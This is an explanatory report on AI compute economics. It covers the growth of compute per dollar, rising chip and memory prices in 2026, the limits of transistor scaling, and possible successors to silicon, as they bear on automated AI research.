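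Post-training an existing model avoids some of the waiting, and better algorithms can shorten the runs, as in Davidson's model of retraining. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far these workarounds can go. If algorithms keep improving at the recent pace, cutting a 90-day run to a week without losing capability would take a little over two years, although automated researchers might do it much sooner.

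Spreading a run over more chips also shortens it, but leaves fewer chips for experiments. Suppose a company spends a tenth of its yearly research compute on training one new model, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. If the run lasts three months, it occupies 40 per cent of the company's research chips. Using all of them would cut the run to about five weeks, assuming the work divides perfectly. To go faster on the same chips, the company would need better algorithms. If these cut the computation to a quarter, the run could finish in nine days, but the automated researchers could not run any experiments until it was over.

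## How fast is computing getting cheaper?

In the long run, how much more compute automated researchers could get depends largely on compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that this figure rose about 49 per cent a year for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025.

Two much faster trends are easy to confuse with the falling cost of computing. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, mostly because companies spent more on chips. The cost of getting a given result from an AI system has fallen about 13-fold a year, and cheaper chips explain only a small part of that.

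### What a dollar of AI chips buys

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total computing performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 types of chip from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, and the best-selling ones count most. A dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations a second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 trillion by the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters rises 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent interval for the annual growth rate is 36 to 66 per cent.

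Compute per dollar rose unevenly. It grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The GB300, the later Blackwell chip, gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, the leading chip of the previous generation. Growth slowed again once most buyers had switched. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply a rise of only 2 or 3 per cent between the last two quarters of 2025.

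The twelve quarters include only one change of chip generation, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty about the long-run rate. A longer comparison gives some reassurance, because it also shows an improvement of about 49 per cent a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so performance for the money rose 37-fold in nine years.

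Epoch AI measures a chip's performance in bit-operations per second, which is the number of operations the chip can perform in a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Suppose a chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both come to 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second. A developer who learns to train models with 8-bit numbers gets twice as many operations from the same chip, but the number of bit-operations stays the same. The 49 per cent figure therefore leaves out most of the gain from shorter number formats, and useful compute per dollar has probably risen faster.

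The figures do include some of that gain when a chip handles a short format disproportionately fast. By Epoch AI's numbers, a GB300 equals nearly four H100s when measured in bit-operations but only about 2.5 when measured in 8-bit operations. On the 8-bit measure, it would be slightly worse value than the earlier GB200, which is as fast and costs less.

The estimate also uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real workloads rarely reach. It includes only the price of the chip, not servers, networks, buildings or electricity. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin. This partly explains why one Google chip, the TPU v6e, appears to be 2.5 times better value than Nvidia's GB300.

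### Why older series give different rates

Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, found that the price of computing had fallen tenfold about every four years over the previous couple of decades, but that by then a tenfold fall was taking roughly twelve. Those rates are equivalent to growth in computing per dollar of 78 and 21 per cent a year. At Epoch AI's 49 per cent, a tenfold improvement takes a little under six years.

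Grace used the theoretical performance of graphics processors and results from a general benchmark. Neither measured specialised AI chips, which have improved partly in ways that a general benchmark would miss. The data were also poor. Grace called the investigation "cursed" and warned that noise could hide half an order of magnitude of progress, or roughly a factor of three. Over five years, an error that large would change the estimated growth by about 25 per cent a year. Epoch AI's newer series is better because it weights each chip by its sales, but it starts in 2023, so it can't show whether the slowdown Grace saw was real.

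The measured rate of improvement also depends on the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* covers a longer period but counts only 32-bit operations. Developers now mostly train models with shorter numbers, so a new chip that was much better at AI work but no better at 32-bit arithmetic would show no progress in this series. The series is useful for tracking one kind of calculation over many years, but it understates the gains for AI.

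### Prices turned upwards in 2026

Epoch AI's series misses the rise in rents that followed, because it ends in 2025 and gives most chips a single price for as long as they are on sale. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most people in the industry had expected rents for these older chips to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. By mid-October 2026, the transaction price was $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two sources use different indices, but taken at face value, their figures mean that a dollar of rent bought 38 per cent less computing on an H100 than it had a year earlier.

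Newer chips became even more expensive. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median advertised rent for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because better chips joined the group. In late November a B200, another Blackwell chip, rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so renting a B200 cost over a third more per operation than renting an H100 at the October price, even though Blackwell chips are better value to buy.

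Renters may be paying for things that a count of operations ignores, such as memory and fast links between chips. Epoch AI includes these in its index of the world's capacity to run AI agents. Its *Data Insights* reports that this index grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's capacity for 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold.

Memory has become much more expensive. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two common types of DRAM, the working memory in computers, were four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year before. They then rose by about 80 per cent in the second quarter and 40 per cent in the third, with another 20 per cent expected in the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together, these increases would triple the early-2026 price. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of parts, and some data centre operators postponed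 or cancelled projects. SemiAnalysis also reported that TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, was short of capacity for 3-nanometre-class wafers.

The market researcher TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly. Its forecasts, reported in *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026), imply that DRAM will cost between 8 and 31 per cent more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. But the shortage may get worse. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters.

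Rents have risen because demand has outrun supply, not because chip technology has stopped improving. High prices should eventually bring in more supply, but new factories take years to build. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Suddenly automating AI research would increase demand even more. Compute could therefore become more expensive just when automated research required more of it, so a company can't assume that the 49 per cent trend would hold during an intelligence explosion.

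### Better value or bigger budgets?

The estimate that the compute stock grows 3.3-fold a year comes from a trend Epoch AI fitted to quarterly chip sales, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The trend measures growth in new sales, but a stock built up from steadily growing sales soon grows at the same rate. By January 2026 the stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

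Sales of new compute have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The total stock of compute still tripled in 2025, but its growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, appear in the data.

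If compute grows 3.3-fold and compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must grow 2.2-fold. The effects of cheaper chips and higher spending multiply, so logarithms give each one's share of the growth. The logarithm of 1.49 is about a third of the logarithm of 3.3, so cheaper chips account for about a third of the growth. That share ranges from 26 to 42 per cent across Epoch AI's interval for compute per dollar.

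The table shows the same calculation for shorter periods, using Epoch AI's quarterly sales data, and for the largest training runs. All growth rates are per year.

| | Compute | Compute per dollar | Spending | Share from cheaper compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, overall trend | 3.3-fold | 1.49-fold | 2.2-fold | 33% |
| AI chips sold, early 2023 to early 2024 | 6.1-fold | 1.03-fold | 5.9-fold | 2% |
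| AI chips sold, early 2024 to end of 2025 | 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 48% |
| Largest training runs | 5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold | 22% |

Cheaper chips accounted for one third of the growth on average, but their share rose sharply. In 2023 almost all the growth came from higher spending, though the table slightly exaggerates this because the data for some manufacturers start only in 2024. Over the next two years, cheaper chips accounted for nearly half of the growth. Measured in 8-bit operations, their share would be closer to 40 per cent, because the GB300 compares less favourably in that unit.

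AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, divided the growth differently and got a similar answer. It projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65. Better chips would then account for about 37 per cent of the growth.

A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's total if the company's share rises. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, when it had roughly 11 per cent of the world's stock. If OpenAI's compute kept growing fourfold a year and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, OpenAI would own every AI chip in the world in less than five years, so growth in the leading companies' compute will have to slow towards that of the whole industry.

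### The falling cost of a given result

The price of using AI is falling much faster than the price of chips. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If compute per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, other causes must account for the remaining factor of nearly nine. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips explain only about 16 per cent of the fall. Most of the rest comes from software, including smaller models that match older, larger ones in ability, and some comes from competition between sellers.

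Estimates of this rate vary widely. Epoch AI earlier gave a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold, and cites other researchers who found a fall of 24.5-fold for one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold for another. A score that only the best model can reach is expensive at first, but the price usually drops quickly once several companies offer models that can reach it.

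Falling costs matter for an intelligence explosion because the same budget can run more AI researchers of a given ability. They are weaker evidence of what it costs to make a more able one. Distillation, for example, makes old results cheap to reproduce, but someone has to pay for the large model first. Although AI of a fixed quality is rapidly getting cheaper, the best AI is getting more expensive to create, because the cost of the largest training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year.

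### If spending stops rising

Most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending, so sceptics infer that AI progress will slow when budgets stop growing. Budgets are already under strain. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion that year and over $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, their investment was also on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would need savings, borrowing or new shareholders to fund further growth. If compute per dollar rises 49 per cent a year, spending must grow 68 per cent a year for new compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Annual spending would then rise from $770 billion in 2026 to more than $10 trillion by 2031, about a third of current US economic output.

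Higher budgets may also buy less than they seem to. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that major cloud companies' investment will rise 98 per cent in 2026 and 50 per cent in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47 per cent in 2026 to 68 per cent in 2027. For every $100 the companies invested in 2025, they would spend $105 on everything except memory in 2026 and $95 in 2027. All the additional money in 2027 would go on memory, and much of it would pay for higher prices.

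*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth might affect AI progress. It measures progress by METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

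In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to Jones's equation with experimental compute as the only input. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows *r* times as fast as experimental compute. The model also assumes that a company divides its compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, so slower growth in compute slows both the growth of training runs and algorithmic progress. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates in the past, their growth rates must be proportional, and halving the growth rate of compute halves that of time horizons.

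The forecast of the delay uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028, and assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. AI systems would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. They would reach 80 per cent seven years later than the trend suggests.

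The model also gives a rough estimate for the harsher case in which spending stops growing. Suppose compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, and now grows 1.49-fold through cheaper chips alone. With *r* at 0.95, the value that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, effective compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year instead of tenfold. Time horizons would double every 21 months instead of every seven, about a third of the former pace. That pace would change in proportion to any change in the 49 per cent yearly growth from cheaper chips.

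Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family used practically the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. More compute lengthened the time horizon roughly in line with the model, with some levelling off for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delays would be much longer. For example, AI would become able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider such limited evidence decisive.

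A more important limitation is that the model rules out a software explosion by assuming that extra research labour, human or AI, has no effect on algorithms. This is the extreme case where labour cannot replace experimental compute at all. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say the forecast holds only until such an explosion begins. They also tried a version with human researchers, in which halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But human staff numbers grow slowly, by a factor of about 1.6 a year at OpenAI, so that version doesn't test the effect of adding millions of AI researchers.

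The forecast therefore supports the sceptics' inference only if compute remains the bottleneck. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, METR expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat, though more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. It also expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed progress up again. The order of these events could matter a great deal, because automated researchers will have a rapidly expanding stock of chips if they arrive while budgets are still growing, but will have to rely on better software and cheaper chips if budgets level off first.

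## What makes computing cheaper besides smaller transistors?

If spending on AI chips levels off, compute can grow only as fast as compute per dollar improves. Compute per dollar rose 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, although transistor scaling had already slowed, so other sources must account for much of the gain. Whether the trend lasts depends on how much more improvement those sources can provide.

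### What smaller transistors still provide

For decades, each new generation of manufacturing put about twice as many transistors on the same area of silicon for little more money. The transistors also switched faster, and until the mid-2000s a chip full of them used no more power than before. Chip makers still name each generation after a length in nanometres, but that length no longer matches any particular part of the chip.

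Shrinking transistors now saves much less money than it used to, according to Davies and Sankaralingam's *Defying Moore*. Moving a circuit from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one reduces its area by 86 per cent, but a wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made, costs 2.6 times as much. The cost of a transistor fell by 38 per cent between the 12- and 7-nanometre generations, by 16 per cent between 7 and 5, and by only 4 per cent between 5 and 3.

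Smaller transistors also speed up only part of the work. Suppose a language model spends 64 per cent of its running time on arithmetic, 26 per cent waiting for data from memory, and 10 per cent on operations too small to keep the chip busy. Davies and Sankaralingam estimate that on a 3-nanometre chip of the same size, the arithmetic would run 14.5 times as fast, because the chip holds 6.7 times as many circuits and each is about 2.2 times as fast. The small operations would run about 2.6 times as fast, and the memory would be no faster. The job would then take 0.64/14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10/2.6, or about 0.34 of the original time, a 2.9-fold speed-up. Three generations of Moore's law would traditionally have brought an eightfold speed-up. Davies and Sankaralingam checked their model against a real change of chip. It predicted a 2.3-fold speed-up for the language model BERT, and the measured speed-up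 was 2.1-fold.

### Dally's breakdown

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, published the best-known account of where the other gains came from. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) compares the K20X, a chip from 2012, with the H100, which performs about a thousand times as many operations per second when running AI models. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which is about 5,000 times as fast as the K20X. The last column gives each factor's share of the gain from the K20X to the B200, on a logarithmic scale.

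| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chips | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% |

These gains are per chip, and the chips now use more power and cost more. By Dally's figures, efficiency improved 1,250-fold while speed improved 5,000-fold, so the B200 uses about four times as much power. The price of Nvidia's best data-centre chip has risen about 23 per cent a year since 2007, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). At that rate the price would rise almost twelvefold in twelve years, so speed per dollar would improve a little over 400-fold.

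Nvidia has an interest in this account because it designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, so a small figure for manufacturing leaves more of the credit to its own engineers. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, it also promotes the thousandfold gain as "Huang's Law", after its chief executive. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that one version of this law implies growth of 138 per cent a year, but object that it compares 16-bit operations on a chip from 2016 with 4-bit operations on a chip from 2024. The 2024 figure also assumes that half the numbers are zeros. Without the fourfold gain from shorter numbers and the twofold gain from zeros, a thousandfold improvement in eight years falls to about 130-fold, or 84 per cent a year. Part of the remaining gain comes from putting two pieces of silicon in one package.

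The small factor for manufacturing is also open to question. Davies and Sankaralingam estimate that the same circuit shrinks more than fivefold between 16 and 5 nanometres. Dally's factor of 2.5 covers a longer span, from 28 to 5 nanometres, so it cannot reflect the full increase in transistors that fit in the same area. Nvidia used many of the extra transistors to build circuits that the table lists under other headings. Even an engineer who knew every later design trick in 2012 could not have fit them all on a 28-nanometre chip.

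### Shorter numbers

A chip that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 32 can move four times as many numbers through the same wires and memory. The reduction in energy for multiplication is larger, because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. In the measurements Dally uses, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 0.2, a 16-fold difference. This probably explains why reports of the same thousandfold gain differ on how much came from shorter numbers. The Next Platform attributes only a factor of four to shorter numbers, in line with the number of bits, and a factor of a hundred to "architecture".

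Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed on actual chips. By that rule, going from 32 bits to 4 gives an eightfold gain, equal to about five years of growth at 49 per cent. Dally's factor of 32 would equal almost nine years. Epoch AI's 49 per cent leaves out most of this gain, so developers got it on top of the measured trend. They cannot get it again, because a 4-bit format can represent only 16 values. Going to two bits would double the speed once more but leave only four values, and a single bit would leave two.

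Accuracy becomes a problem well before that. Dally told The Next Platform that simply switching from 8 bits to 4 makes accuracy drop "precipitously". Nvidia's researchers therefore give each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that the few available values cover the range the group needs. They also cut off extreme values, and have tried spacing the values logarithmically instead of evenly, which reduces the worst rounding error at 4 bits from 33 per cent to 9 per cent. Such methods have made 4-bit numbers usable for running many models, but they don't remove the floor.

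### Circuits for matrix multiplication

Most of an AI model's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A general-purpose processor does this inefficiently because it has to fetch each instruction, decode it and load the numbers it needs. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction. When an instruction performs a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, which takes 1.5 picojoules, overhead uses 95 per cent of the energy.

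In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The first ones multiplied two four-by-four matrices in a single step, using 64 multiplications and additions. Each instruction had about the same overhead as before but did far more arithmetic. For the most efficient instruction in Dally's comparison, overhead is only about 16 per cent of the energy, so removing all of it would make the operation just 1.2 times as efficient. Later tensor cores handle larger blocks, but most of this gain has already been made.

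Chips can also skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips since 2020 do this if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, which in theory doubles their speed. Developers have to force a model into that pattern, which may make it less accurate. According to SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year*, "no one" does so. Nvidia advertises a speed of about 1,980 trillion operations a second for the H100 with 16-bit numbers, but its speed without skipping is 989 trillion. If SemiAnalysis is right, Dally's thousandfold gain has been closer to 500-fold in practice. Dally hopes that skipping other kinds of zeros will bring further gains, so some of the promised speedup may still come.

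### Larger chips and faster memory

Lithography machines can print only a limited area at a time, and the largest AI chips have reached that limit. Nvidia's B200 joins two maximum-size pieces of silicon so that they work as one chip. This doubles both the speed and the amount of silicon, so it does little for compute per dollar. Joining smaller pieces can save money, because a tiny defect then spoils less silicon. Manufacturers already reduce the losses from defects by including spare circuits. Nvidia switches on at most 16,896 of the H100's 18,432 arithmetic units, so that faulty ones don't ruin the chip.

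Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. In 2016 Nvidia began to place stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, where many more wires can connect them, and the speed at which its best chip could read data more than doubled. Since 2007, however, memory speed has grown 23 per cent a year while 16-bit arithmetic speed has grown 62 per cent, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Per dollar, the growth was only 8 per cent a year for memory and 41 per cent for arithmetic. For work limited by memory speed, computing has therefore become cheaper far more slowly than the headline rates, and the memory shortage of 2026 has made this worse.

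Moving data farther also takes more energy. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from separate memory chips takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying two such numbers. Reading it from a small memory next to the arithmetic takes 5 picojoules. Some companies, such as Groq, therefore build chips that keep a model's numbers on the processor itself. On-chip memory takes up so much space that a large model must be spread over many chips, which need very fast links between them. Nvidia presented its first chip derived from Groq's design in March 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote*).

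### Systems, utilisation and profit margins

Large models no longer fit on one chip. Dally estimated in 2023 that it took 20 chips just to hold a copy of GPT-4. Companies therefore design whole cabinets of chips as a single machine. One Nvidia cabinet contains 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, with links fast enough for the AI chips to share a model. Its successor, Vera Rubin, combines seven types of chip in five kinds of cabinet-sized system, according to Nvidia (2026). Nvidia says this approach gives the lowest cost per token in the world, but that claim is partly advertising. Nobody has separated the contribution of system design from that of better chips.

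Better software can make existing chips faster. Over about two and a half years, software improvements made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on a standard set of training tests. Further gains are possible because processors still spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Meta used only 38 to 43 per cent of its chips' peak speed when it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model. Running chips at their full peak speed would therefore make training only about 2.5 times as fast, which equals a little over two years of growth at 49 per cent a year.

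Google and Amazon save money by designing chips for their own data centres. They can leave out features that other buyers want, and they don't pay Nvidia's profit margin. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's Trainium2 gives 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a smaller advantage than Google's TPU v6e has. These ratios reflect both better design and cheaper purchasing. They leave out the cost of developing the chips, which is worth paying only if a company needs a great many of them.

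Nvidia's accounts show roughly how much cheaper lower profit margins could make computing. In the year to January 2024 it had revenue of $61 billion, production costs of $17 billion and research costs of $9 billion, according to a reader's comment under *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023). If Nvidia had charged only enough to cover those costs, each dollar would have bought about 2.3 times as much computing. Competition could lower prices that far, but the gain would come only once, and a shortage of chips raises margins.

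### Is there an accelerator wall?

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) argues against the idea that clever design can replace better transistors and keep compute per dollar rising after transistor scaling ends. An accelerator is a chip that specialises in one kind of work. Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the specifications of more than 2,600 processors to predict how much faster a chip should be from better or more numerous transistors alone. They then divided each accelerator's actual improvement by the predicted one and treated the result as the return on specialisation.

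In most fields, the gain from better chip design was small. Chips for mining Bitcoin became 510 times as fast for their size, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of 1.7 for better design. The fastest video decoder was 64 times as fast as the slowest, and all of the difference came from its transistors. Moving from general-purpose processors to specialised chips brought an enormous one-time gain. After that, designers mostly improved performance by adding circuits to work in parallel, which requires more transistors.

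Neural networks were the exception. On reprogrammable chips, designers improved the performance of two image-recognition networks by up to six times more than better transistors alone could account for. Fuchs and Wentzlaff thought this was because the field was young, and expected the gains to level off as it matured. They also assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last generation of transistors, but 3-nanometre chips are now in mass production.

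By a rough estimate, smaller transistors could account for most of the progress in Nvidia's chips since 2018, apart from three doublings that are hard to repeat, much as Fuchs and Wentzlaff would have predicted. In Dally's chart, speed rose from 261 trillion operations a second for a 12-nanometre chip of 2018 to 20,000 trillion for the B200, a 77-fold gain. The three doublings came from going from 8 bits to 4, skipping zeros and adding a second piece of silicon. Without them, the gain is 9.6-fold. By Davies and Sankaralingam's figures, going from 12 to 5 nanometres makes room for about 4.5 times as many circuits, each about twice as fast, for a factor of 8.9. (The B200 uses a refined 5-nanometre process.) Heat keeps real chips from using all of that speed, so design probably contributed more than the small difference between 8.9 and 9.6.

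Davies and Sankaralingam are more hopeful about design. They modelled a 12-nanometre chip called Galileo, which omits much of what a general graphics chip needs, and found that it could outperform Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 and 5-nanometre H100. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports an advantage over 7-nanometre designs of 2.5-fold for running models and 2.2-fold for training them, and concludes that better architecture now yields larger gains than better transistors. But Galileo has only been simulated, and while the comparison shows that today's chips are some way from the best possible design, it doesn't show that design can keep improving for decades.

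In a later paper, *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (2026), Wentzlaff and Qixuan Yu model the next eight generations of manufacturing after 3 nanometres. They estimate that to keep performance growing at its past rate with current design approaches, chips would need at least 78 times the area and cost at least 117 times as much to make. Stacking layers of circuits adds area without widening the chip, but the layers heat one another. Yu and Wentzlaff calculate that liquid cooling could keep a limited number of layers running, so heat may be less of an obstacle than earlier researchers feared. The extra silicon would still add to the cost, reducing compute per dollar.

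### How much is left?

Several of these routes have a ceiling that follows from simple arithmetic.

| Route | Largest further gain | Years of growth at 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-bit numbers instead of 4-bit | 2 | 1.7 |
| No instruction overhead | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Full use of each chip instead of 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia's prices cover only production and research | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| All four | 14 | 6.6 |

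Nobody will reach all of these ceilings, and the table leaves out routes with no obvious limit, such as better memory, stacking and new chip designs. Dally expects roughly another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from skipping more zeros, using better number formats and moving data less. That would equal about six years of improvement at 49 per cent a year, so the two estimates are similar in size, although they cover different things.

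In an intelligence explosion lasting a few years, a tenfold gain would be very valuable to automated researchers, particularly the part that comes from software, because it needs no new chips. But it could not sustain growth for decades. That would require either a long series of new ideas as productive as the tensor core or a replacement for the silicon transistor.

### Kurzweil's long curve

Ray Kurzweil expects a new technology to replace integrated circuits, because similar replacements have happened before. In *Where will technology lead us?* (2002), he plotted 49 famous computing machines of the past century and found that computing power had grown exponentially since long before the integrated circuit. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits, so he counts Moore's law as the fifth "paradigm". Kurzweil explained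 in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that each technology followed an S-shaped curve. For example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and then the transistor, which works quite differently, replaced them.

This history is good evidence that cheaper computing doesn't have to end when transistor scaling does, but it doesn't show that the next technology will arrive on time. A curve through past data gives no reason for the trend to continue. Kurzweil offered one in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), arguing that people use the more capable methods from one stage of progress to create the next. Models of an intelligence explosion include the same feedback, but Kurzweil's argument leaves out the opposing effect of ideas getting harder to find, so it can't show whether the growth will last.

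Whoever draws the curve also has a lot of freedom in choosing which machines and units to use. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's update of the chart, notes that it leaves out thousands of machines that fall below the frontier. The data behind *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth* list the same H100 twice, with one entry double the other because it counts 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones. Both entries assume that the chip is skipping zeros.

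Kurzweil's forecasts are specific enough to test. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computation per dollar had grown a billionfold since he was a student and would do so again in 25 years. Another billionfold gain in that time would require growth of 129 per cent a year. At 49 per cent a year, computation per dollar would grow about 21,000-fold in 25 years.

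The 2023 post, which extended Kurzweil's curve, predicted that computing would be about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030. Its predicted doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and shortened after that, which implies a gain of at least 7.8-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI measured a 2.5-fold gain over that period. For work that also moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the gain would be about fivefold. Only work that moved from 16 bits to 4 could have matched the prediction, and using even fewer bits can provide little further gain.

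A former chip designer replied to the post with a longer comparison. The first hundredfold improvement in price and performance after 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one after that took eleven. The last works out to an improvement of 52 per cent a year, close to Epoch AI's figure. The record supports Kurzweil's claim that computing keeps getting cheaper, but the pace has slowed in recent decades, and the curve requires it to speed up.

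### What could replace silicon transistors?

In 2002 Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to be computing in three dimensions. Stacked memory has since become standard in AI chips, but it supplements flat silicon processors rather than replacing them.

Optical computers use light to do arithmetic. A beam's brightness represents a number. Sending the beam through a component that blocks part of the light multiplies the number, and collecting several beams on one detector adds their numbers. Analogue electronic computers do the same with voltages and currents. Both can multiply matrices with very little energy, but noise limits their precision, and converting numbers to and from digital form also uses energy. Neither reduces the energy needed to fetch a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip, which would still be 640 picojoules even if multiplication used none.

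Neither kind had become a serious rival by 2026. All 24 chips in Epoch AI's price series are digital silicon. Dally does not consider other materials competitive yet, though his employer would have much to lose if they were. The unusual designs that have reached customers, such as Groq's processors and Cerebras's plate-sized chips, arrange ordinary transistors in new ways. Light already carries data between cabinets of chips, and this use is likely to grow well before optical arithmetic does. Nvidia has announced its designs as far ahead as 2028. A new technology would need years after that for its factories and software to be built, so it is unlikely to affect the cost of computing much this decade unless AI speeds up its development considerably.

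### The energy limit

Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the heat released by any computer that erases information, whatever its parts are made of. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. This is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. Random thermal motion would cause errors in a computer operating that close to the limit, so another commenter on the 2023 post suggests 100*kT*, or about 4 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, as a realistic minimum.

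Current chips use far more energy than this minimum. Dally rates the H100 at 9 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, so one multiplication and addition together use about 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules. If they erase about 1,000 bits, which is only a rough guess, the realistic minimum is 4 × 10<sup>−16</sup> joules, and the H100 uses about 500 times more than that. If energy efficiency improved by 49 per cent a year, chips would reach the minimum in about 16 years. One of Nvidia's experimental chips is already closer, with almost 96 trillion 4-bit operations per joule.

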